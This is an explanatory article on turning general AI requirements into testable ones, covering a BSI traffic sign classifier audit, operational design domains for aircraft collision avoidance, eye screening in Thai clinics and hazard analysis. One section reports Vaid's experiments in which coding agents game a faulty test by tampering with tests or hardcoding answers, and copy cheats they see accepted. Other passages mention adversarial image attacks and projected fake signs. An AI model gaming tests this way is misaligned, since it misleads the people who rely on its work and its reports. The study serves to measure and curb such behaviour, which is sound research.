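# Tailoring AI requirements to a system and its operating environment before testing

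## From a general AI requirement to one that can be tested

AI assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that an AI system meets its requirements in its intended use. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or of a property it must have, that is precise enough to check. Many published AI requirements lack that precision because standards bodies and auditors write them for whole classes of systems, most of which they have never seen. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues proposed this requirement for road vehicles: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." A tester cannot apply it until someone decides what performance means, how much error is acceptable and which conditions make up the worst case.

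A sentence of this kind is a general requirement because it leaves the measure, limit or conditions open. It becomes a tailored requirement once someone specifies all three for a particular system and gives reasons for them. An invented example for a camera system that reads speed limits might be: "In daylight, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, on signs within 40 metres, the system shall read no more than one limit in 500 as higher than it is." A tester can check whether the system meets this requirement, but no test can show whether one in 500 is strict enough, because that depends on the reasons behind the number.

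### The component and the system around it

A trained model needs pre-processing, which puts raw sensor data into the right form, and post-processing, which turns the model's numerical outputs into something the rest of the machine can use. The model and this processing together make up the AI component. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a web page from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes where such a component fits in a car. Cameras, laser scanners, radio links and storage in the vehicle supply the data. Software processes each data stream separately or merges the streams first. The component's output then controls the steering, brakes and accelerator, either directly or through conventional software.

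The harm an AI error causes depends on the whole system. Suppose a classifier mistakes an 80 km/h sign for a 30 km/h sign. If the car only shows the result on the dashboard, the driver is puzzled for a moment. If the car sets its own speed from the sign, it brakes hard in fast traffic. The second car needs a much stricter requirement, even though the model, the image and the error are the same in both.

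Conversely, a system can fail even when a component does its job perfectly. BSI describes attackers who project a traffic sign onto a wall or show one on an electronic billboard. A camera picks it up just as it would a metal sign. A classifier that identifies the projected sign correctly meets any accuracy requirement written for it, but the car still obeys a fake sign. BSI says the AI system should use context, and a requirement for that has to cover more than the classifier.

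### From the environment to the test

Engineers in safety-critical industries usually define the operating environment and the system requirements before they write requirements for a component. The operating environment is everything around the system in use that can affect it, such as weather, road layout, other drivers and other machines. From this, engineers select the conditions under which the system has to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). They then write system requirements, which apply to the whole product, such as "keep the car at or below the posted limit".

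The next step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could lead to harm in its environment. For a car that takes its speed from signs, one hazard might be reading a 30 km/h sign outside a school as 80 km/h. The analysts judge how bad the outcome could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent it. They use these judgements to set requirements for the components, such as how often the classifier may confuse those two signs, how quickly it must respond, and what the speed controller must do when the sign and the stored map give different limits. Testers then check each component against its requirements, and afterwards the assembled system against the requirements for the whole.

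Real projects are more iterative than this. If an analysis finds an intolerable hazard, the engineers change the design or narrow the ODD, and the component requirements change too. The safety claim about the car still depends on the component tests. If the tests are good, the components meet their requirements, and if the components meet their requirements, the hazard is rare enough.

For hand-written software those last links are fairly strong. A programmer can point to the lines of code that implement a requirement, a reviewer can read them, and a tester can choose inputs on either side of every condition in the code. Learned behaviour takes most of this away. Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a white paper from BSI, the German inspection association TÜV-Verband and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI, put the difficulty down to three properties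 of AI systems:

- The space of possible inputs is far too large to test exhaustively. Even a colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels can take 256³⁰⁷² different values, a number with more than 7,000 digits.
- Behaviour depends strongly on the training data, so inconsistencies in the data, or deliberate tampering with them, can have grave consequences.
- The inner structure of most current models does not lend itself to human reading, which makes faults and attacks hard to find and to fix.

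A requirement on a learned component nearly always ends up as a statistical one, a limit on the error rate over some population of inputs. Testers draw a sample from that population and count the errors. Choosing the population matters as much as choosing the limit, because a model can do very well on one set of images and badly on another that looks much the same to a person.

Berghoff and colleagues also tried to rate how well auditors can currently assess such systems. They scored technical aspects against phases of the life cycle on a scale from 0 to 10, and acknowledged that they based the scores on experience and intuition. Traceability, risk management and to some extent performance scored highest, because auditors can borrow methods from classical software there. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most further work. Even a convincing set of tests is valid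 only for a limited time. The engineer Stefan Held argues that the ODD is usually too complex and changeable for anyone to guarantee lasting error-free behaviour. Operators therefore have to monitor the system and keep checking whether the argument for its safety still holds.

### Fifty requirements for vehicles

The worst-case error requirement belongs to a catalogue from AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project BSI ran with the car-parts supplier ZF and the security-testing company TÜViT. According to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the project aimed to develop general requirements for AI in vehicles, along with matching test methods and tools, for a limited part of a very wide field. A BSI official quoted in eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* said the agency wanted industry partners because "testing standards cannot be developed on paper".

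Alagarswamy and colleagues started from existing rules for conventional vehicle software, mainly ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. They extracted the parts relevant to AI and added their own wording. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) lists some of the test methods they took over, including fault injection (provoking faults on purpose), stress tests, error guessing, and tests based on experience in the field. Other methods needed more adaptation. For example, ISO 26262 recommends comparing a function's design model with the finished code, which makes little sense for a neural network that nobody can read. The team turned this into a requirement to explain the network's decisions, so that someone can compare them with the designers' intentions.

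The catalogue's 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over the whole life cycle, but not fairness or privacy. Some apply to the entire vehicle system and others only to the AI component, because approval authorities examine a vehicle at each step of its integration.

Alagarswamy and colleagues then marked every requirement in their catalogue as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended for each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Under ISO 26262, a function's ASIL depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how well someone can control the situation and how severe the injuries could be. ASIL A carries the lowest risk and ASIL D the highest. An auditor who knows a function's ASIL can therefore pick out the requirements that apply.

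The team also rated each requirement on how hard it is to apply in practice, how much effort it takes to make it concrete for a new use, how testable it is, and whether the test relies on measurement or documentary evidence. They published these ratings for three examples.

| Requirement | ASIL A to D | Applicability | Effort to make concrete | Testability | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
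| 7: performance within the allowed worst-case error | Highly recommended at all levels | Complex | Major | High | Measurement |
| 30: independent training, test and evaluation data | Highly recommended at all levels | Simple | Minor | High | Evidence |
| 33: explained decisions, for comparison with the intended design | Highly recommended at all levels | Complex | Minor | Medium | Measurement and evidence |

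Requirement 7 has high testability but takes major effort to make concrete, so the test is easy to run once the hard work of deciding what to test is done. The ASIL grading does not help with that decision because it does not supply a number, and requirement 7 has the same grade from ASIL A to ASIL D. A dashboard display and an emergency brake therefore have the same requirement wording.

A year earlier, TÜViT's three authors had proposed an audit framework for machine learning that pairs sets of general requirements with refinements for each application (Markert, Langer and Danos, 2022, *GAFAI*). The framework starts from risk, on the reasoning that existing audit schemes fit machine learning poorly. The car project tried this pairing in practice.

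### The traffic sign audit

Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten uses of AI in vehicles to choose one for trying out the catalogue. They dropped route planning, driver monitoring and the prediction of other road users' behaviour, chiefly because a direct attack on the AI in these uses seemed unrealistic. They also dropped collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation, because these need large models and have fewer suitable public datasets. That left lane keeping, road user detection and a traffic sign assistant. They chose the traffic sign assistant because it was the simplest, but acknowledged that the other two matter more for safety. This was reasonable for a first trial, though it means the method's best-documented success is on the easiest case.

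A traffic sign assistant uses a forward-facing camera. A detector draws boxes around the signs in the picture, and a classifier names the sign in each box. The team built only the classifier. They trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that researchers often use as a baseline, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of images in 43 classes of sign. They did not augment the data with artificially altered copies of the images. Von Twickel reports that the classifier was right more than 99% of the time on ordinary images. The team assumed that the assistant only informs the driver, but noted that it might count as ASIL A if a car used its output to regulate speed. They selected requirements for that level.

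The auditors assessed each requirement in three steps. First, they chose and justified the parameters, if the requirement had any, with help from domain experts where necessary. They then described the procedure, which was either a technical test or an examination of evidence. Finally, they gave a verdict of pass or fail.

For requirement 7, the team chose accuracy as the performance measure, more than 90% as the limit and heavy rain as the condition. They reasoned that the car drives in Germany, where heavy rain is common, and that an assistant with 90% accuracy is still reliable enough. To test the requirement, they used software to draw artificial rain over images from outside the classifier's training data, covering all the classes. The classifier identified 2,031 of the 2,580 images correctly, or about 79%, so it failed. Chance does not explain the gap, since the sampling uncertainty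 with that many images is under two percentage points either way.

The team then reinterpreted the same requirement, taking an attack as the worst case. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps, each pushing the model further towards a mistake, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Accuracy fell to about 21%, with 552 of the 2,580 images correct, and the classifier failed again. It is unclear how much this result means for a car on the road. The limit was 0.3, and if that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, as is common, every pixel could shift by up to 30% of its range, which a person would easily notice. PGD also needs digital access to the image before it reaches the classifier. Alagarswamy and colleagues point out that physical attacks, which alter the scene itself, are a larger threat and more important to test.

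Alagarswamy and colleagues say Requirement 30, on independent datasets, has no parameters, so they skipped the first step. They examined the code and documentation and found that the developers had split the images into three sets before training began, with no image in more than one. They judged the sets independent and gave a pass. But "independent" has an unstated parameter, which is the unit that has to differ between sets. Two frames from the same video of the same sign are different images, yet the second is an easy test for a model trained on the first. They make this point themselves and advise keeping all images from a scene in the same set, but the evidence they report for the pass is the split, not a check by scene. A tailored version of the requirement would specify whether the unit is the image, the recording, the street or the day.

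For requirement 33, the team had to decide what a correct decision should depend on, and chose the figure on the sign, its colouring or its shape. They then applied Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the image regions that most influence a decision, to 60 random images from each class. The most influential regions were in the middle of the image, where the sign is, and the team judged the requirement met. This test is of some use for catching gross errors, such as a classifier that recognises signs by the trees behind them, but it is lenient. The images are close crops, so the middle of the picture is nearly all sign, and a heat map over the whole sign does not show whether the network used the digits or only the red ring. The team mentions that an automatic test could measure how far the background influences a decision, but someone would have to set and justify a limit on that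 influence.

### Where the 90% came from

Alagarswamy and colleagues give the 90% limit as an example. They say the proper value could depend on the ODD, on safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle and on the level of automation, with domain experts supplying the reasons. They did not derive the figure from a hazard, and no analysis established what happens when the assistant misreads a sign, so nobody can tell whether 90% is too lax or too strict.

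Accuracy has a similar gap as a measure because it counts every mistake equally, whether the classifier confuses two warning signs or reads a 30 speed limit as an 80. The test set of 2,580 images is 43 times 60, which suggests 60 images for each class. If so, a classifier could misread every image of four speed limits, get everything else right, and pass with 90.7%. A hazard analysis would have caught this, because analysts would have identified which confusions lead to harm and set separate error limits for them.

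Heavy rain is common in Germany, which is a good reason to test in it but doesn't make it the worst case. Heavy rain at night, with headlights reflecting off the road and mud on the sign, is rarer and probably worse. BSI lists widely varying light, reflections, partly hidden signs, damaged or dirty signs and dirty sensors among the conditions that a reliable system has to handle. "Heavy" is also a loose term. Simulation software lets users set the strength and structure of the drops, and the same classifier might have passed with lighter ones. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to judge whether those settings represent real rain.

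Finally, the catalogue applies requirement 7 to the entire system, but the team tested only a classifier, using images already cropped to the sign. Rain also makes signs harder to detect. If a detector found 90% of signs in such weather and the classifier read 79% of those correctly, the system would show the driver the right sign about 71% of the time. Later stages can improve accuracy, because a car films the same sign many times as it approaches and software that combines several readings may correct a wrong one. Testing the classifier alone does not show which effect is larger.

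Despite these limitations, the team showed, as intended, that an auditor can turn broad requirements into tests with clear verdicts. They also showed that a precise verdict can easily rest on parameters with no derivation behind them.

BSI's later work moved towards deriving testable requirements from general ones. The trade outlet B2B Cyber Security describes a successor project, AIMobilityAudit, in which the same three partners were to develop concrete test criteria by September 2024. Von Twickel lists its plans, which cover more complex systems, industry-grade products and a technical guideline for vehicle approval. In January 2025 BSI submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. That March, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles.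 According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, they did so because approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop such systems. By May 2026 the group had a draft reference document. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the draft includes an improper definition of the intended use among the risks.

BSI has continued to write general catalogues in other fields. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* describes one with almost 100 criteria. usd's *A5* reports on a 2026 BSI draft for auditing the trustworthiness of AI, whose first module is not specific to any technology or application. Anyone who applies that module to a particular product will have to fill in the same blanks as the traffic sign team.

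### What could have filled the blanks

Several kinds of information could have settled the choices in the traffic sign audit:

- A description of the assistant's role and its ODD. This would establish whether the car merely displays the sign or acts on it, on which roads, and in how many millimetres of rain an hour.
- A hazard analysis with a safety target, the highest acceptable probability of a harmful failure. Engineers can work back from that target to an error rate for each dangerous confusion, where the team had a single round number for all 43 classes.
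- A collection of corner cases, meaning rare inputs or unusual combinations of ordinary conditions that the system may handle wrongly. Testers could pick the worst case from these instead of taking a common one.
- A threat model: who might attack, with what aim, access and knowledge. Someone with a sticker and a ladder calls for a different test from someone inside the car's software, and the budget of 0.3 would need a justification in either case.
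- Records of the training data and settings. They would show that the classifier had trained without any simulated rain, and from which recordings each image came.
- The design of the processing and any redundancy around the model, such as the combination of several camera frames or a comparison with a map. This determines how many classifier errors the system can absorb.
- A decision on what the explanations are for and who will use them, which would give the heat maps something firmer to meet than a look by eye.
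- The plans for monitoring and logging in operation. If the car can recognise rain that is too heavy and switch the assistant off, the classifier does not have to cope with that rain at all, and logs from the road would show how often this happens.

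## Describing the system's role and its operating environment

The traffic sign team defined their assistant's role with one assumption, that it only informs the driver. Aviation engineers describe a system's role at length in a concept of operations, a document that covers who uses the system, what they want from it, which tasks fall to the person and which to the machine, and what happens when the system is outside its intended conditions.

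*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a description for pyCASX, a research system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. pyCASX is modelled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up the best manoeuvre in a huge precomputed table. The table is hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so pyCASX uses neural networks to compress it. An earlier set of nine such networks, described in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and gave the correct advice 94.9% of the time.

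The system's role determines how much the other 5% matters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 cooperates with one and may share responsibility, and level 3 decides and acts by itself. pyCASX only advises, and the pilot has to judge whether a manoeuvre is safe before flying it. This supervision may be too weak to justify a looser limit on the networks' errors, because pyCASX is a last resort for conflicts at most 60 seconds away, and a pilot who cannot see the other aircraft has little information to check the advice against.

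The requirement also depends on how long the pilot takes to react. At the highest vertical speeds in the pyCASX specification, two aircraft can close at 10,000 feet a minute, so they lose more than 800 feet of separation if a pilot takes five seconds to respond. A system that allows for this delay has to warn earlier. Werner and colleagues set the reaction time to zero, in line with previous research. This makes the networks easier to specify, but the specification differs greatly from conditions in a real cockpit.

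It also matters whether the model keeps learning in use, because earlier test results still apply only if the model hasn't changed. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) treats learning during operation as an additional category of safety problem. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, allows for other requirements in that case.

### Parameters, relations and frequencies

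Once the system's role is settled, engineers can describe the ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides the ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. For a car, the taxonomy would include speed, and the ontology would include how the smallest possible turning circle depends on speed.

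*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters lie outside the product, such as wind, dust or the brightness of a camera image. Operational parameters lie inside it, such as altitude, speed and pitch. System health parameters, which are easy to forget, establish whether the system has to keep working with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Without them, a tester can meet the requirement using only aircraft in perfect condition.

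Ranges alone are not enough, because they allow every combination of the values inside them. For example, a hypothetical car may drive at up to 130 km/h on a dry road but only 80 km/h in rain of 20 millimetres an hour. A speed range of 0 to 130 km/h and a rain range of 0 to 20 millimetres an hour would unintentionally allow it to drive at 130 km/h in the heaviest rain.

The frequency of each condition matters because a requirement on a learned component is usually statistical. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its supplier has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures 94% and passes it. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86% and fails it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would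 be 90.7%. Both testers ran their tests correctly, but they reached different results because the requirement did not specify the mix of animals.

A test set with realistic proportions gives the right overall error rate but contains very few examples of anything rare, so testers also need to search separately for dangerous combinations inside the ODD.

### The whole system and the AI component

Carmakers usually use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "ODD" only for those of the AI component. The distinction is useful whichever terms are used, because a component often works with different quantities from the system around it.

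pyCASX has one network-based component for vertical advice (VCAS) and another for horizontal advice (HCAS). Werner and colleagues specified a domain for the whole system and then derived one for each component. Some of the entries compare as follows:

| Condition | pyCASX as a whole | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference between the aircraft, up to 10,000 ft either way | Not listed |
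| Vertical speed | Up to 5,000 ft/min either way | Same | Not listed |
| Horizontal speed | 0 to 600 knots | Not listed | Same |
| Distance between aircraft | Radio range of at least 20 nautical miles | Not listed | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 60 s |
| Bad weather | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |
| Pilot reaction time | Not listed | 0 s | 0 s |
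| GPS error | Not listed | None | None |

VCAS needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft, because a 500-foot separation poses the same problem at 20,000 feet as at 40,000. The limit of 10,000 feet is the vertical distance two aircraft cover between them in 60 seconds if one climbs and the other descends at the system's full rate. The horizontal figures are related in the same way. Two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each close a gap of 20 nautical miles, or about 122,000 feet, in a minute. If someone later raises the speed limit for the whole system, these calculations show which component limits and which radio requirement must also change.

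Other choices would have given the same networks a different domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) takes the networks' immediate inputs as the domain and sets the other aircraft's vertical speed to zero, because only one aircraft took avoiding action in earlier experiments. A perfect result under that assumption is no evidence of how the networks perform when the other aircraft is climbing. Werner and colleagues also criticise another research consortium's horizontal domain, which has six parameters, fewer than half as many as theirs. That domain does not restrict the type of aircraft, so helicopters could end up in the training data.

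The component's domain can be wider than the system's, which can make the model more robust because it trains on a broader range of data. It can also be narrower than the job demands, as in a take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues. Their AI component covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level, so the model inside the component covers only altitudes from zero upwards. The rest of the component then has to recognise a take-off from a low-lying airport and handle it some other way. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the product is not for cargo aircraft or someone has missed a requirement.

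### Tables, polytopes, ontologies and probabilities

The pyCASX domains are tables in a format adapted from ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving. Each row includes or excludes a condition, and a pilot, a programmer and a regulator can all read it. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format cannot express conditions that involve several parameters at once or that unfold over time. For the car in the rain, the table would have to include the full range of each parameter, and therefore also the unwanted combination. Any parameter missing from the table is assumed to be irrelevant, and someone has to check that assumption separately.

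A polytope, a shape with flat faces, can express some of these relations. For the car, with speed *v* in km/h and rain *r* in millimetres an hour, the rule *v* + 2.5*r* ≤ 130 excludes the unwanted corner. It allows 130 km/h in the dry and 80 km/h in the heaviest rain. But braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the true limit is probably a curve, which flat faces can only approximate. Engineers can also split the domain into many small pieces, called micro ODDs, and set limits for each.

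Wiesbrock uses "ontology" more broadly than Christensen and colleagues, to mean a structured description of everything in the environment, its properties and the logical rules that connect them. For an automatic train, this would include tracks, signals, crossings, weather and people near the line. Testers can use it to check whether they have left anything out. Its rules are all-or-nothing, so they can rule out snow in July but cannot express that summer is usually warmer than winter.

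Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities. The standard tool is a Bayesian network, which needs a table of probabilities for each condition that depends on others. These tables grow quickly. A condition that depends on five others with four values each needs entries for 1,024 combinations. In Wiesbrock's version, engineers specify only how common each condition is by itself and describe the dependencies as functions. Algorithms then calculate the full set of probabilities, which testers can use to draw test cases in realistic proportions and to work out how many they need. The method's main weakness is that many of the probabilities for a new service will start as guesses.

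### Building an ODD from recordings

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), build the domain from data instead. They treat each recorded condition that belongs in the ODD as an anchor point *xᵢ*. Each anchor has a local affinity, a number that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance along a bell-shaped curve. For a single parameter and a curve of width *wᵢ*, it is:

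αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²)

The method combines the local affinities into one value for any condition *x*:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

This has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. A condition is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold.

Suppose a drone's log contains two flights, in crosswinds of 10 and 14 knots, and both curves have a width of 2 knots. A crosswind of 12 knots is 2 knots from each anchor, so both local affinities are exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. A crosswind of 16 knots is also 2 knots from the nearest anchor, but 6 knots from the other, whose local affinity is only about 0.01. The combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.99, or about 0.61. With a threshold of 0.7, 12 knots is inside the ODD and 16 knots is outside, so the method more readily includes conditions between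 recordings than conditions beyond them.

The method calculates the width of 2 knots from the number of anchors and the distances between neighbours. Anchors in crowded regions get wider curves and isolated ones get narrower curves, so a single odd recording has little influence. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some recordings and choose a value that would wrongly exclude no more than an agreed share of them, such as 10%. They can also supply conditions that must stay outside, and the method then shrinks the most influential curves until the affinity at each of those points falls below a chosen limit. People still choose the share and the limit, and they need to justify both, as they would any other number in a requirement.

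Christensen and colleagues tried this on the two collision avoidance components, with 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. They already knew the intended ranges, so they could check the result against a million sample points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD, whatever the threshold. Accepting every point would have scored 79% for VCAS and 74% for HCAS. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid recordings, the method accepted only 59% of the points in the VCAS domain and 46% of those in the HCAS domain, because the recorded flights had not covered large parts of either.

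They also removed one region from the VCAS data and measured what share of the points in that region each method still accepted. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, accepted 55%. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% once the team marked the region as off limits.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that recordings contain only conditions that someone has already met, so the method leaves out valid conditions that nobody recorded. They point out that it also keeps any dangerous conditions in the recordings. A near miss in the flight log counts as normal operation unless a person labels it otherwise. The aviation test was also favourable to the method, because the known ODD made the omissions visible. On a new kind of system, nobody would know that half the domain was missing. The team did not test what happens when conditions shift after development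 or when some labels are wrong.

Leaving out valid conditions is the less dangerous of these errors, provided the system can respond safely to conditions outside the specified range. Experts also overlook things, and a log containing a single cargo flight would have exposed the Mach 0.4 limit. Recordings are best used to check the experts' table. If a recorded condition falls outside the table, either the table or the operation is wrong. If a region of the table has no recordings, no evidence supports the model there. Neither source covers a parameter that nobody thought of and no sensor measured. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can never fully remove this kind of uncertainty.

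Werner and colleagues found guidance from the aviation regulator EASA unclear on whether developers may specify an operational design domain (ODD) from collected data, and assumed that they may not. They used existing datasets only to look for parameters they had missed. Johann Christensen is an author of both papers.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google encountered a mismatch between a component's domain and its surroundings when it took an eye-disease model to Thailand. Nurses there photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to check for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and results could take ten weeks. MIT Technology Review's 2020 article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the model could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result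 in under ten minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in 11 clinics use Google's AI system for screening patients for diabetic eye disease, and interviewed them. The developers had designed the system to reject poor images to keep its answers accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the system also needed an internet connection, and each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

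The rejection rule worked as intended, but the model was meant for good photographs, and the clinics took some of theirs in dim rooms. If a system rejects 20% of images and gets 90% of the rest right, only 72% of all images get a correct answer. The system would still meet a 90% accuracy requirement if testers counted only the images it accepted. A requirement tailored to these clinics would also set a minimum share of patients who leave with a usable result, given the clinic's own lighting and connection.

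Google's researchers changed the process around the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a new procedure in which eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of automatically referring every such patient. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that the system performed about as well as retina specialists in community screening. Even so, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in the Thai study were rejected. Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand and reports more than 600,000 screenings.

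A chatbot's operating environment includes how users describe their problems. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study from February 2026 in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but with less than 35% accuracy when people presented the cases in conversation.

### When the environment is software

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks. Its ODD has to cover the tools it can use, the files and accounts it has permission to change, the text it receives and the other agents it works with, while weather and lighting rarely matter.

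Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much such conditions matter in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents could list, read and write files, run the tests and submit their work, using at most 20 tool calls. The instructions told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, and forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it did either to pass the faulty test.

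In some conditions, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic label marked each entry as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if it had not. The results below are all for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, but they come from several experiments, and small differences between rows mean little.

| What the environment contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
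| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

A specification that listed only the model, the task and the tools would treat all seven rows as the same environment. The relations between parameters also matter, as they do for speed and rain. For example, an honest teammate's warning was much less useful once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record. Tighter permissions would solve only part of the problem. If the test file were read-only, agents could still write code that returns the answer the faulty test expects.

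Earlier events can also change how a model behaves, even when its weights are fixed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, although the record for that problem was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. The ODD should therefore include the length and content of the conversation.

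The number of agents and the connections between them matter too. Vaid placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

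These rates differ between models. Without an accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. With one, the rates were 86% and 58% respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, and never copied the cheat. Replacing the model therefore means repeating the tests, even if nothing else in the environment changes.

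The experiments do not establish how often agents at work encounter an accepted cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Developers can make accepted cheats rarer by changing the environment, and Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. If developers cannot rule out accepted cheats, the requirement should include that condition. A hypothetical requirement might read, "With another agent's accepted rule violation in view, the agent shall break the same rule in no more than one task in 100." Even 84 clean runs would not establish that an agent meets this requirement, because an agent that cheats 3% of the time would complete 84 runs without cheating about once in 13 attempts.

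## From hazard analysis to a number the model must meet

No hazard analysis supports the limit of one rule violation in 100 tasks, and none supported the 90% figure in the traffic sign audit. In aviation and rail, engineers usually start from the accident they want to prevent, decide how rarely it may happen, and work back to what each part of the system has to achieve.

### What the analyses produce

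A hazard analysis usually produces a table of the ways each function could stop working or give a wrong result, and the severity of each. In aviation, severity determines the safety target. For large aircraft, engineers usually accept a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours, a major one once in 100,000 and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Severity also determines the integrity level, called the development assurance level (DAL) in aviation. It rises from D for minor failures to A for catastrophic ones.

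The DAL determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test their work, but it doesn't set an error rate. In conventional aircraft, engineers apply numerical targets only to hardware, which fails at a measurable rate. Software gets only a DAL, so setting an error limit for a neural network requires a step that established practice lacks.

Engineers use a fault tree to divide a target among the parts of a system. They put one failure at the top and work down through its possible causes. They add the probabilities of rare causes if any one of them is enough to produce the failure, and multiply the probabilities of independent causes if all of them have to occur together. For a hypothetical target of ten missed warnings in 10,000 flights, they might allow one for the display, two for the wiring and seven for the detector.

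Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) produces constraints instead of probabilities. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops and ask when each command would be unsafe, for example because it is missing, late or too short. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) applies a version of the method to a car's emergency braking, with a controller that learned by trial and error. In such a system, releasing the brakes too early would be an unsafe command, and the matching constraint would be to keep braking until the danger has passed. STPA suits learned components because they can cause harm even when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers such hazards in road vehicles.

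The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists writing safety requirements after developing mitigations. The order matters because a higher error rate is acceptable in a model if another part of the system catches the errors.

### Whether a model has a failure rate

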